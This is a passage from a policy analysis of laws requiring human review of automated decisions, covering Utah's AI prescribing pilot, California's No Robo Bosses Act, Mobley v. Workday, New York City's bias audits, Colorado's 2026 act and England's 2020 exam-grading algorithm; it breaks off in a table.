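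To advance, Nolla needs doctors to agree with 95% of its prescriptions. If they disagree with exactly 5 of the first 100, the true rate of disagreement could be as high as about 10%. Some disagreements will be matters of taste, so the state will have to examine each one to know which are errors. The ban on serious adverse events is stricter in principle but is a weak test, because software that seriously harmed one patient in 2,000 would still have a 78% chance of getting through 500 patients without such an event.

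All these figures are reliable only if doctors recognise every error, later patients resemble the first ones and the company doesn't change the software. Doctors miss some errors, and a software update could make the earlier cases a poor guide. A cautious regulator would restart at least part of the count after a major update.

Sampling in the third stage catches common faults more reliably than rare ones. If the software writes 1,000 prescriptions in a month and ten are wrong, a random 10% sample will miss all ten about a third of the time. Monthly sampling would probably find the problem within a few months, but by then patients would have used the wrongly prescribed medicine. Reviewing every reported side effect helps if patients report them.

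### Whose prescription is it?

Every prescription in the pilots carries the name of a licensed doctor. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy describes each renewal as "signed and approved" by a physician, directly or through a protocol that physicians set for the AI. Approving a protocol doesn't count as sign-off in the sense used here, because the doctor hasn't seen the patient's case before the prescription takes effect. The doctor's name still matters for liability. The state also requires the companies to insure themselves or buy malpractice cover, and Nolla's terms of service cannot exclude its liability for medical harm, according to the office's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026).

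On 24 November 2026 the same office published a draft law that defines review much more strictly. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) explains that a licensed provider would have to evaluate the specific output for the specific patient before it reaches that patient, and have the authority to reject it. Checking only a sample, or checking afterwards, would not count. The draft also excludes review by a clinician with too many cases or too little time. That describes Cigna's doctors well, although the draft concerns clinical care, not insurance.

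By this standard, Nolla's second and third stages involve no meaningful review. The draft would still allow them, but only under temporary agreements like the present ones. It would also treat whoever controls the system, including the developer, as a health care provider. Patients could sue these parties for malpractice and recover the full amount from any one of them. The draft is not yet law; the state has asked for comments and intends it for the 2027 legislative session.

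## Hiring and firing in California

From 1 July 2027, a California employer that fires someone mainly because of a software score must first have a person confirm the score. Governor Gavin Newsom signed this requirement into law on 30 September 2026 as part of Senate Bill 947, the No Robo Bosses Act. The act also forbids employers to rely on software alone. No other US state has such a ban, according to *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). The act's rules on human review don't cover hiring. Job applicants have to rely on California's civil rights and privacy regulations, which often let an employer reject people without anyone reading their applications.

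### Sole reliance and primary reliance

The best-known case behind such laws comes from an Amazon warehouse in Baltimore. In a letter that The Verge published in 2019, a lawyer for Amazon wrote that its tracking system "automatically generates any warnings or terminations" for low productivity without input from supervisors. The SmarterArticles blog post *No Robo Bosses Act* (2026) recounts that Amazon denied that software fired anyone and said supervisors could override the system. The warehouse had about 2,500 full-time staff and dismissed roughly 300 for inefficiency in about a year. These figures don't show how often supervisors used the override.

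Under the California act, whose final text appears in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), an employer may not rely solely on an automated decision system to discipline or dismiss someone. An employer that relies primarily on the system's output must direct a person to corroborate the decision. If that person can't corroborate the output, or concludes that it is inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it for the decision. The employer may still dismiss the employee on other evidence.

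An employer that doesn't rely primarily on the score has no duty to corroborate it. The act doesn't define "primarily", so a manager who fired someone over a low score and two late arrivals can say that the score was only one factor. Colorado's 2026 law on automated decisions addresses a similar problem with a presumption of influence. In California, once someone shows that the employer used the software, the employer must prove either that it didn't rely primarily on the software or that it followed the rules.

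That clause has a drafting flaw. It applies when the employer used software for a "disciplinary or deactivation decision", although the rest of the act refers to discipline and termination. The word "deactivation" is probably left over from earlier drafts, which also protected gig workers. A court may well treat a dismissal for poor performance as disciplinary, but the employer could argue that it isn't.

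The definition of an automated decision system leaves other gaps. It covers scores, classifications and recommendations that come from machine learning, statistics or data analytics, but excludes calculators, databases and tools that manage access to buildings and computers. The Assembly Committee on Labor and Employment's *SB 947* (2026) describes a Californian software developer whose employer's system dismissed him because of a data error and locked him out of his office and workstation. He lost three weeks' pay. If the system only acted on a wrong entry in a personnel file, without scoring or classifying anyone, the act might not have helped him.

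### One dismissal

Suppose a warehouse in Fresno uses software that analyses staff scanner data and recommends dismissing anyone who picks fewer than 90 items an hour on average over four weeks. One picker has handled 13,600 items in 160 hours, or 85 an hour, so the software recommends dismissing her. But her supervisor had assigned her to train new staff for 20 of those hours, which the software counted as picking time. Without them, her rate is 13,600 ÷ 140, or about 97 an hour.

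A human resources employee opens the file, divides 13,600 by 160 and gets 85. This may be enough, because the act lets the reviewer use "data that was collected or used to produce the ADS [automated decision system] output". The check will catch an arithmetic error but repeats the mistake about the hours. A reviewer who asks the supervisor will learn about the training, and the employer then may not use the score.

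The employer-side law firm CDF Labor Law advises in *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026) that the reviewer will need to look at evaluations, personnel files, work product, peer reviews and witness interviews. That is prudent, but the act lists those sources only as examples of other information, and the word "or" lets the reviewer use the system's own data instead. A prosecutor could reply that redoing the system's calculation from the same data corroborates nothing, since corroboration ordinarily means support from a separate source. The courts will have to settle this, but the act's express permission to use the system's data favours the employer.

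The act also does not specify the reviewer's training, time or authority. It requires "a human", and the employer need not record that person's name, although it will want a record in case it has to prove that the review took place.

When the warehouse tells the picker she is fired, it must give her a separate notice in plain language. The notice must state that the employer relied primarily on software and that a person corroborated the output, name someone she can contact, and state that the employer may not retaliate against her for using her rights. It need not include her score, but she can request a "meaningful, objective description" of the data about her that the software used. If the description lists 160 hours of picking, she will see the mistake.

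This may help her more than the review did, but it comes after the dismissal, and the act doesn't require the employer to reconsider. She can't sue under the act herself, but she can then complain to the state's Labor Commissioner, who can investigate and order temporary relief in the meantime. The attorney general and local prosecutors can also enforce the act, according to the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight* (2026).

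The civil penalty is $500 per violation. If a proper review takes three hours at $50 an hour, it costs the warehouse $150, so skipping reviews is cheaper unless the state penalises at least 30% of the cases. With 300 dismissals a year, the reviews would cost $45,000, while skipping them all would cost $7,500 in penalties if the state penalised one case in twenty. A flagrant offender risks more, because the commissioner or a prosecutor can sue for punitive damages and legal fees.

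### What the legislature removed

Newsom vetoed an earlier bill, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 7* (2025), on 13 October 2025. Its successor began with stronger rules in several respects, but legislators weakened it over the summer of 2026.

| | SB 7, vetoed in 2025 | SB 947, draft of 4 June 2026 | SB 947 as signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is protected | Employees and contractors | Employees and contractors | Employees |
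| Notice before the software is used | Yes, and to job applicants | No | No |
| Duty when relying primarily on software | Review the output and any other relevant information | Conduct an independent investigation | Corroborate, possibly with the system's own data |
| Output that nobody can corroborate | No specific rule | Employer may not use it | Employer may not use it |
| Customer ratings | May not be the only or main input | May not be the only or main input | No limit |
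| Worker's access to data | Copy of the last 12 months | Copy of the last 12 months | Description |
| Worker may sue | No | Yes | No |

The June draft would have helped the picker most. An independent investigator would probably have questioned her supervisor, and the picker could have seen the evidence and sued the employer. Under SB 7, she would have learned at least 30 days before the software came into use what data the software relied on and what quota it measured. The bill lacked the signed act's rule against using output that nobody can confirm, which is the main way the act is stricter.

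In his veto message, reproduced in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 947* (2026), Newsom objected to "unfocused notification requirements on any business using even the most innocuous tools". He also objected to the limit on customer ratings, because ratings can help an employer reward good staff. The limit was gone by mid-June 2026. A restaurant can now dismiss a waiter over a score built entirely from customer ratings if a person corroborates the score, and that person may look at the same ratings.

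Removing contractors from the bill affects gig workers most. California treats most app-based drivers as independent contractors under Proposition 22, a 2020 ballot measure, so the act would probably not help drivers like those Uber's software cut off in Europe. Uber and Lyft were among the bill's registered opponents.

A smaller change affects software that predicts workers' behaviour. The committee describes a product with a "Union Vulnerability Index", which flags groups or sites where staff may organise. The June drafts forbade employers to "predict or take adverse action" against workers for exercising their legal rights, and to base employment decisions on predictions of behaviour. The signed act forbids them to "predict and take adverse action". An employer may therefore be free to calculate the index, as long as it doesn't punish anyone because of the result.

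### Objections from both sides

A business coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce argued that the bill would raise costs, cover low-risk tools and expose even the smallest employers to expensive lawsuits. The final text addresses many of these objections. Employers must provide a review and a notice only when they rely primarily on software to discipline or dismiss someone, so shift-planning software triggers neither requirement. Workers can't sue under the act, though it has no exemption for small employers.

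The coalition also feared that employers would abandon tools that could reduce bias. The concern has some merit, because employers in California can generally dismiss people without giving a reason. The Fresno warehouse could ignore its software and fire the picker on a supervisor's hunch, without corroboration or notice. Under the act, a dismissal based on measured output therefore faces more scrutiny than one based on a supervisor's dislike of the worker. The best reply is that a fault in the software's record of working hours can affect every warehouse the company runs.

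The unions sponsored and celebrated the act, but Lorena Gonzalez, president of the California Federation of Labor Unions (2026), added that there was "clearly still work to be done". They had wanted workers to be able to sue. The law professor Robin Feldman also told the Guardian, as SmarterArticles reports, that only the government can enforce the act. Enforcement therefore depends on the budget of a department whose costs would probably run to millions of dollars a year, according to the Assembly Committee on Labor and Employment. In the act's defence, few people would go to court over a $500 penalty, whereas a prosecutor can combine hundreds of dismissals from one warehouse in a single case. The picker can still sue under other laws, for example if the software put disabled workers at a disadvantage.

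The loss of advance notice is harder to defend. Newsom reasonably objected that workers would learn little from a notice about every scheduling program, but the legislature could have required advance notice only for software that employers use to discipline or dismiss people. The picker would then have had a chance to correct her hours while she still had a job.

Neither side has good figures on how common such dismissals are. The unions cited a 2025 survey by ResumeBuilder, a commercial website, in which 60% of managers used AI for decisions about raises, layoffs and similar matters, and 20% of those let it decide without human input. That would be 12% of all managers surveyed, but the figure doesn't separate dismissals from raises.

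### Hiring under California's civil rights regulations

Regulations from California's Civil Rights Council, in force since 1 October 2025, apply the state's ban on employment discrimination to software that makes decisions about applicants or employees, or helps a person make them. The regulations do not protect independent contractors, according to the National Law Review.

These regulations don't require a person to review rejections made by software, but an employer is liable if the software unlawfully discriminates. Unlawful discrimination includes any disparate impact that the employer can't justify as necessary for the job. If a game that measures reaction time screens out people with a disability that slows their hands, the employer may have to offer them another test.

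The regulations don't require employers to test for bias either, but a judge can consider whether an employer tested its software, how good and how recent the test was, and what the employer did about the results. A company that never tested its software will have a weaker defence than one that found a problem and fixed it. Employers must keep the relevant data for four years.

A hiring tool that works badly may still be lawful under these rules if it works equally badly for everyone. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection recounts that the journalist Hilke Schellmann got high scores from a video interview tool while reading aloud an irrelevant Wikipedia entry in German. A tool like that could reject good applicants at random without disadvantaging any protected group.

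### How much human involvement the privacy regulations require

The California Privacy Protection Agency's regulations on automated decisions apply to employers from 1 January 2027. They cover larger businesses, broadly those with annual revenue above about $26.6 million, and businesses that trade heavily in personal data. They protect applicants, employees and contractors in decisions about hiring, promotion, pay and dismissal.

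The regulations cover technology that replaces human decision-making or substantially replaces it, which means that the business uses the output without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must meet three conditions:

- know how to interpret the output and use it to make the decision;
- review and analyse the output and any other relevant information;
- have the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

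If a reviewer meets all three, the decision falls outside the regulations. An earlier draft also covered software that substantially facilitated a human decision, but the agency dropped that provision in 2025.

This test is stricter than the one in the No Robo Bosses Act. The reviewer in Fresno who only repeated the division may have corroborated the score under the act, but did not analyse other relevant information. The dismissal would therefore still count as automated under the privacy regulations, which the act expressly leaves in force. A large employer that wants to avoid the duties in those regulations has a reason to give its reviewers more time and authority than the act requires.

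In hiring, the test most affects applicants who are ranked low. Suppose 2,000 people apply for a job, software ranks them, and a recruiter reads the top 50 applications. The recruiter is involved in those 50 decisions. Nobody has analysed the other 1,950 applications, so those rejections are probably automated, even though a person chose whom to hire.

The employer must tell those applicants about the technology before using it and, if they ask, explain its logic and how it produced the outcome in their case. It must also let them opt out, unless one of two exceptions applies. The first is that it lets people appeal to a human reviewer who can overturn the decision. The second is that it uses the software only to assess applicants' ability to do the job, and the software works for that purpose and doesn't unlawfully discriminate. Many employers will rely on the second exception, and then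 nobody has to look at the 1,950 applications. An employer could not honestly claim that exception if its tool gives high marks to a Wikipedia entry in German, because such a tool doesn't reliably assess ability to do the job.

### Mobley v. Workday

An applicant who suspects discrimination usually doesn't know which software the employer used or how it treated other people. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, sued Workday, which sells recruitment software to thousands of companies, instead of the employers. He says he has applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform since 2017 and been rejected each time, once at 1.50 in the morning, less than an hour after he applied.

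Mobley filed the case in federal court in San Francisco in February 2023. He alleges that Workday's screening tools disadvantage applicants who are Black, over 40 or disabled. The rejection in the middle of the night suggests that no person read his application. It doesn't show discrimination, because a question about a required licence can also produce an instant rejection.

Federal discrimination law mainly binds employers, and Workday was not Mobley's prospective employer. But the statutes define an employer to include its agents, and Mobley argued that companies had delegated to Workday the task of rejecting candidates, traditionally done by their own staff. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin let the case go ahead on that theory. She distinguished software that merely applies an employer's criteria, as a spreadsheet filter does, from tools that allegedly take part in the decision by recommending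 some candidates and rejecting others. She rejected a second theory, that Workday was an employment agency, and dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination, leaving the claims of disparate impact.

Workday replies that its customers control their own hiring and that its software doesn't make the decisions. The credit agency SCHUFA made much the same argument in Europe and lost. Judge Lin had to decide only whether Mobley's account, if true, would make Workday an agent, and Mobley still has to prove that account.

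On 16 May 2025 the judge gave preliminary certification to a collective action on the age claim. It covers people aged 40 and over who applied through Workday's platform since September 2020 and were denied a recommendation. They have to opt in to join. Workday had said its software rejected about 1.1 billion applications during the period, so the group could be enormous, but the judge did not accept its size as a reason to refuse certification. In July 2025 she ruled that the collective also included applicants whom employers had screened with HiredScore, a product Workday had bought.

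The threshold for preliminary certification is low, and Workday can ask the court to reverse the certification once both sides have exchanged evidence. These rulings allow applicants to seek evidence from the company that holds it, but none decided whether the software discriminates. If courts uphold the agency theory, vendors will have a strong reason to test their products, because one biased model can shut the same person out of jobs at hundreds of employers.

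California's civil rights regulations similarly define an agent to include anyone who performs an employer's traditional functions on its behalf, such as screening applicants, even if software does the work.

### New York City's bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, forbids employers to use an automated hiring or promotion tool unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates about the tool at least ten business days before using it. The law doesn't require a person to approve or review a rejection.

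The auditor calculates the rate at which the tool selects people of each sex and each racial or ethnic group, then divides each rate by that of the most successful group. If a tool selects 30% of men and 21% of women, the ratio for women is 0.70. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.80 as a warning sign. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so the employer can publish 0.70 and keep using the tool, subject to ordinary discrimination law. The audit also leaves out age and disability, so it would not test the age claim at the centre of the Workday case.

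Few employers have published the required documents. Lucas Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 student investigators look for them on the websites of 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Some of the other employers may use no such tool, so the missing documents don't prove that they broke the law.

Others may use a tool that falls outside the city's definition. The rules cover an employer that relies solely on a score, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. This is more precise than "primarily" in the California act, but the employer still first decides for itself whether the rules apply. It can avoid an audit by deciding that its recruiters give the score no more weight than an interview.

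The city relied heavily on complaints to enforce the law and received two between July 2023 and June 2025, according to a December 2025 audit by the New York State Comptroller. City officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. Operators at the city's helpline misdirected three-quarters of the auditors' test calls about automated hiring tools. An inspector who finds no audit on an employer's website must find out how recruiters use the score to know whether the employer has broken the law.

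## Colorado's 2026 law on automated decisions

Colorado's Senate Bill 26-189, which Governor Jared Polis signed on 14 May 2026, applies to decisions from 1 January 2027. It lets companies use software to refuse people loans, homes and jobs, but they must tell those people about the software and usually give them a chance to have a person reconsider. The state's supporting rules presume that a software score influenced a hiring decision if the person who made the decision saw the score, unless the employer proves otherwise.

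### The law it replaced

The Colorado General Assembly passed a more demanding act, *Senate Bill 24-205*, in 2024. It covered AI systems that made a consequential decision about someone or were "a substantial factor" in one. Developers and deployers had to use reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. Deployers also had to have a risk management programme and write impact assessments, which set out how a system might discriminate and what the company was doing about it. A developer that discovered its system had discriminated, or probably had, would have had 90 days to notify the attorney general, according to JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill*.

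The act was due to take effect on 30 June 2026. Businesses thought its duties were too broad, according to Lathrop GPM's *Colorado Enacts New Law Regulating Automated Decision-Making Technology*. Attempts to amend it had stalled in two regular legislative sessions and a special one, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Colorado AI Act Hits a Wall* (2026). By late April, Elon Musk's company xAI had sued to block the act, and the US Justice Department had joined the case on xAI's side. Legislators introduced the replacement on 1 May and passed it on 12 May. The final votes were 34 to 1 in the Senate and 57 to 6 in the House, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026).

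The new act drops the duty of care, the risk programmes and the impact assessments, which is a large gain for businesses. "Reasonable care" is a vague standard, and a lender could have spent heavily on assessments without knowing whether a court would find them sufficient. A duty to send a notice within 30 days is easier to plan for and to check.

Applicants lose protection against faults that do not show up in any single case. If a model refuses 20% of white applicants and 35% of equally reliable Black applicants, a person reviewing one refusal cannot see the disparity. An impact assessment might have uncovered it before anyone applied. The 2024 act would also have entitled people to the principal reasons for a refusal, and to human review where technically feasible. The new statute keeps a form of human review but does not expressly require reasons.

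Discrimination remains illegal under Colorado's other laws, and the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* does not allow the use of software as a defence. A court divides fault between the developer and the deployer, and neither can use a contract to make the other pay for its share. A recruitment vendor in Workday's position therefore could not pass its share of the damages on to employers that use its product as intended.

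### Seven areas, with large exemptions

The act covers decisions about a person's access to something in any of seven areas. It also covers decisions to offer a person terms so much worse than other people's that they may amount to a refusal.

| Area | What it includes | Main exemption or concession |
|---|---|---|
| Education | Enrolment and opportunities | Schools may use their existing procedures under the federal student records law |
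| Employment | Jobs with an employer-employee relationship | None specific |
| Housing | Renting or buying a home in Colorado | None specific |
| Finance | Financial and lending services | A federal refusal letter can serve as the notice if it contains the same information |
| Insurance | Underwriting, pricing, coverage and claims | Insurers subject to Colorado's separate law on insurance algorithms count as compliant |
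| Health care | Health-care services | Organisations under the federal health privacy law are mostly exempt, except as employers |
| Government | Essential services and public benefits | None specific |

The act would do little for a patient whose insurer used a tool like nH Predict to stop paying for a nursing home, because the federal privacy law covers health plans.

The act also excludes calculators, databases, spam filters, advertising, routine scheduling, fraud-prevention software, and tools that only summarise or organise information for a person to read. Such a law would probably not have helped Uber's drivers, because Uber's software suspended many of them for suspected fraud and the employment rules require an employer-employee relationship.

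General chatbots are exempt if nobody has marketed, configured or intended them for consequential decisions and the developer's terms forbid that use. But a recruiter who pastes 40 CVs into a chatbot and asks for the best five intends to use it for a hiring decision, so the employer probably loses the exemption. The chatbot's developer still has no duties under the law if it never offered the product for hiring.

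Even in a covered area, the act applies only if the software's output "materially influences" the decision. The output must be more than a trivial factor ("non-de minimis") and must also affect the outcome, for example by ranking people or limiting the options. The act would apply if a landlord used a tenant score to choose between two applicants, but not if he looked at an applicant's score and refused her because he had already rented the apartment.

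Colorado's threshold is much lower than the one in California's privacy regulations, which cover software only if it replaces or substantially replaces a human decision. CCIA (2026), a technology industry group, complained that the difference would leave companies with conflicting rules in different states. Colorado's threshold is also lower than the European test in the SCHUFA case, which is met when a lender "draws strongly" on a score.

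### Two hiring managers

Attorney General Phil Weiser adopted rules under the act on 19 November 2026. Under Rule 6.2, as quoted in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026), a rank, score, classification or recommendation about a person is "presumed to Materially Influence" the decision if the deployer reviewed it "before or during the decision-making process".

The rules illustrate this with a hiring manager. Suppose a firm in Denver has eight candidates for an engineering job, and its software scores them from 58 to 91. The manager reviews everyone's work samples, interviews all eight and looks at the scores. The presumption applies because the manager saw the scores while deciding. But the firm can probably rebut it with evidence of the review, such as interview notes and comments on the work samples. If the firm succeeds, the act does not cover the software, and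 the seven rejected candidates have no right to a notice or a second look.

In the other version, the manager hires the top name on the ranked list without looking at anything else. The firm cannot rebut the presumption because it has no independent review to cite, so the act covers all seven rejections.

To rebut the presumption, an employer can show that the person who made the decision independently analysed substantial information other than the software's output, and had the time reasonably necessary to do so. It can also show that this person had the authority to conduct their own review and the expertise to judge the subject. It also helps if the decision went against the software's output.

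Such evidence proves that the manager did some work, but not that the score had no effect. A manager who has seen the score of 91 may ask that candidate easier questions and sincerely believe that the interviews decided the outcome. The attorney general had to choose a substitute measure because nobody can observe the score's influence directly. A firm that wanted stronger evidence could hide the scores until the manager had written down a ranking.

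Interviews also don't show independent review if the software chose who got one. If 200 people applied and the software passed only eight to the manager, it limited the manager's options, which the statute lists as a way of affecting the outcome. Notes from those eight interviews are not evidence that anyone independently reviewed the other 192 applications.

An August draft of the rules applied the presumption only when the output also matched the final decision, according to Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions*. The adopted rules instead let the employer offer a mismatch as rebuttal. If the software ranks a candidate first and the manager rejects her, the firm now needs records to show that it departed from the ranking.

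Many employers may lack such records. Staney has worked in recruitment for 20 years and can't remember anyone asking a recruiter to show how they reached a decision. Employers tracked only how fast recruiters worked. The rule gives employers a good reason to have someone examine applications properly before rejecting them, and to record what that person did.

Its weakness is that the firm judges its own evidence first. If the firm concludes that it could rebut the presumption, it sends no notices, and the candidates may never learn that they had a score to dispute. Only the attorney general can then test the firm's conclusion.

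### From refusal to review

When the act applies, the company must give notice that it uses the software. A prominent link near the application form is enough. After an adverse decision, it has 30 days to describe the decision and the software's role in plain language and explain the person's rights. On request, it must also name the software, its version and its developer, and give the types and sources of personal data used, as far as the developer supplied this information.

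Suppose the second manager in Denver rejects a candidate on 1 March 2027. The firm must write to her by 31 March. If she asks for more information, it has 15 days to answer. If she requests a human review on 5 April, it must confirm the request within 10 days and finish the review within 45 days, by 20 May. By then, someone else may have had the job for eleven weeks. The act requires the firm to reconsider her application, but not to create another job for her. Reconsideration helps a refused borrower more, because a bank can change its mind without taking a loan away from anyone else.

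The candidate can have the firm correct false facts, such as the wrong dates of employment. This right does not cover opinions, predictions or scores. If the software gave her 58 because wrong dates showed her as unemployed for three years, she can have the dates corrected and ask the reviewer to disregard the score.

She may have trouble finding out that the dates were the problem. If a notice lists "employment history" and "test answers" as types of data, she can't tell from it which of them counted against her. Kerry Thornhill, a graduate student at the University of North Texas, argued in a comment on the draft rules, Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, that people need to know the grounds for a decision before they can object usefully. Federal law already requires lenders in Colorado to give reasons, but employers and landlords generally don't have the same duty when they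 reject someone on their own assessment.

Companies must offer the review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", a limit that the EU's credit directive lacks. The statute does not define the phrase, but the November rules add guidance. The hardest cases will involve large numbers of people. Suppose a supermarket chain's software rejects 10,000 job applicants a year and 5% of them ask for a review. If each review takes half an hour, they take 250 hours in total. The chain could call that unreasonable because it has already filled the jobs. The attorney general could answer that the chain has still saved most of its time, since spending five minutes on each of the 10,000 applications would have taken 833 hours.

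### What the reviewer has to do

The statute defines "meaningful human review" in more detail than most laws on automated decisions. It specifies the powers a reviewer must have and the steps they must take, and meeting most of these requirements leaves evidence that an inspector could request.

| Requirement | Possible evidence |
|---|---|
| Has authority to approve, change or override the decision | Job description, past reversals |
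| Considers relevant, available primary evidence | List of documents the reviewer opened, notes |
| Has training for the review | Training records |
| Does not default to the system output | Written reasons, pattern of decisions |
| Has enough information to understand the output's purpose, limitations, types of input and principal factors | The developer's documentation, explanation of the score |

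"Primary evidence" would include the candidate's CV and work samples rather than the software's account of them. This makes Colorado's standard harder to meet than California's duty to corroborate a dismissal. The reviewer in Fresno who only repeated the software's division would probably fail in Colorado for ignoring other available evidence. But California requires its check before the employee loses the job, while Colorado requires one only afterwards and only if the person asks.

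The last requirement depends on the developer, which must supply instructions for human review and information about the system's limitations. The company doesn't have to give reviewers source code, model weights or other trade secrets. Reviewers can work without the code, but they will struggle if a vendor cannot explain which factors produced the score.

Checking that a reviewer "does not default to the system output" is harder. Constant agreement with the software doesn't prove that a reviewer is defaulting to it, since the software may be good. But if one reviewer upheld all 400 refusals in a year, including several where the software had plainly used the wrong data, the company would have trouble claiming that the reviewer was thinking independently. The statute also doesn't specify how long a review should take, although time is one factor in rebutting the presumption.

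Under the adopted rules, AI "may not assist" in the review. A reviewer therefore can't have a language model summarise a long file, which makes sense because the summary might omit the same fact that the first system missed. The reviewer can presumably still look at the original score, since they must be able to understand it. But the ban makes each review slower, and a company can use the extra cost to argue that reviews are not commercially reasonable.

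### Too fast for business, too weak for privacy groups

The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, objected to the timetable in October. Writing for the Chamber in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asked for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first duties under them, or else a grace period or staged dates. Weiser's office had said it would concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" at first, but Crenshaw replied that this promise was not binding and that the office had given no examples of such violations. The office had also published no estimate of compliance costs.

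AFSA (2026), a trade association for consumer lenders, made a similar complaint in September, warning that companies might have two months or less to set up human review, including trained reviewers, access to evidence and a way to track requests. They ended up with 43 days between the adoption of the rules and 1 January, which is very little time to build the record-keeping that a rebuttal depends on. But companies had known the basic duties since May, because the statute defines human review.

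Crenshaw also wanted a narrower presumption, closer to the wording of the act. The act expressly allows "presumptions, illustrative examples, and objective indicators", so the attorney general clearly had the power to create a presumption. The better argument for narrowing it is that the act requires an output to affect the outcome, while the presumption can apply even when a manager glanced at a score and ignored it. The employer can then rebut the presumption only if someone kept notes.

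The privacy group EPIC wants stronger rules. In July, EPIC, the Consumer Federation of America (CFA) and Fairplay, which campaigns on behalf of children, submitted joint comments on several of the act's terms, including "materially influence" (EPIC, CFA and Fairplay, 2026). The definition of that term matters because a company whose software falls outside it owes people no notice or review. The three groups pressed for stronger rules again in October, and EPIC sent one of its lawyers, Kara Williams, to testify at the public hearing.

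### Enforcement and xAI's lawsuit

Only the attorney general can enforce the act. A violation is a deceptive trade practice under Colorado's consumer protection law. Under the 2024 act, the penalty was $20,000 per violation, according to JURIST. The company must keep records for three years to show that it complied.

Until 2030, the attorney general must first give a company 60 days to correct a violation if correction is possible, unless the violation is knowing or repeated. A company can send missed notices late, but a job candidate gains little from a review that comes five months after it was due. The correction period also gives a careless company less reason to prepare before the first complaint, although it would have trouble claiming ignorance a second time.

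The legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for the act in the 2026–27 budget year, assuming it would need an extra 0.4 of a full-time post. That adds two days of work a week to oversee employers, landlords, lenders and others across the state. The department can also use its existing staff, but it is unlikely to inspect many companies unless people complain. People refused a job or a flat cannot sue under the act themselves, but they can still sue under other laws, including Colorado's ban on discrimination.

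xAI's lawsuit may delay even this enforcement. The company challenged the 2024 act as a violation of the US Constitution. One of its claims rests on the dormant Commerce Clause, a doctrine that limits states' power over trade beyond their borders. That argument may be harder to make against the new act, which drops the duty of care and the public disclosures that xAI faced under the old one. The new act mostly requires developers to give customers documentation and keep records, and the maker of a general chatbot can avoid even those duties by not offering the chatbot for consequential decisions.

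On 27 April 2026, Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung suspended enforcement after xAI, the Justice Department and Weiser jointly asked for a delay, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026). xAI has 28 days from the final adoption of rules, including rules under a replacement law, to request a preliminary injunction. The suspension ends 14 days after the court rules on that request, according to Proskauer's *Major Developments Put Colorado’s AI Law on Ice Ahead of Implementation*. The state may not investigate or penalise violations that occur before the suspension ends. If the adoption on 19 November was final, xAI has until 17 December to file. Staney reported on 3 December that the rules were not yet final, which would make the deadline later.

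It is less certain that the suspension protects companies under the new act. Staney reads it that way and may well be right, because the new act rewrote the same part of Colorado's statutes. But the judge issued the order before the new act existed, and both the Denver Gazette and Baker McKenzie described the ban on enforcement as applying to the 2024 act. The order also does not postpone the duties themselves, so a company that sends no notices in January risks enforcement if Staney is wrong.

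## Exam grades: England's 2020 algorithm and the rules on machine marking

The government cancelled England's summer 2020 exams because of the coronavirus, and a statistical model set students' A-level grades that August. Universities base admission on these grades. Ofqual, the exam regulator, designed the model and required every exam board to use it. Students had no right comparable to the one in Colorado's law, which will usually let a rejected applicant ask a person to reconsider. The model lowered 39% of the grades that teachers had proposed, and the government abandoned it four days after students got their results.

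### How the model set a grade

Ofqual asked schools for the grade each student would most likely have achieved in each subject, and for a ranking of the students. It wanted rankings because research suggests that teachers rank students more accurately than they predict their grades. Except in small classes, the model used the rankings but not the schools' grades, according to Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020).

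The ranking determined the order of the students, and the school's record largely determined how many of them got each grade. The model began with the school's A-level results in the subject over the previous three years. It adjusted them if this year's students had done better or worse than their predecessors in their GCSEs, the exams taken at 16. For each grade, the formula was:

P = c + r(q − p)

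Here P is the predicted share of the class reaching that grade or better, and c is the share of the school's past students who did so. The national relationship between GCSE and A-level results gives an expected share for this year's students, q, and for past students, p. The factor r reduces the adjustment when GCSE results are missing for some students.

Ofqual illustrated this with a class of 35. In earlier years, 42.7% of the school's students had got a B or better. Based on GCSE results, 43.7% of this year's class and 38.3% of its predecessors were expected to do so. With r at 0.89, the prediction was 42.7 + 0.89 × (43.7 − 38.3) = 47.5%, so the top 17 students in the ranking got at least a B. The formula also predicted that 96.9% of the class, or 34 students, would pass, so the student ranked 35th failed, whatever grade the teachers had proposed.

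Exam boards then adjusted the grade boundaries nationally, which could move students near a boundary up or down.

### A strong student at a weak school

Suppose 20 students take biology at a school where none of the 60 biology students from the past three years got above a B. One of the 20 has GCSE results in the top tenth nationally, and her teachers predict an A*, the highest grade. Her classmates and the 60 earlier students are all in the sixth of ten GCSE bands. In Ofqual's illustrative figures, 36.1% of students in her band got an A*, compared with 0.2% in the sixth band. Because she is one of 20 students, she raises the predicted share of A* grades by a twentieth of that difference, or 1.8 percentage points.

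| Grade or better | School's past results | Adjustment for her GCSEs | Prediction | Students out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
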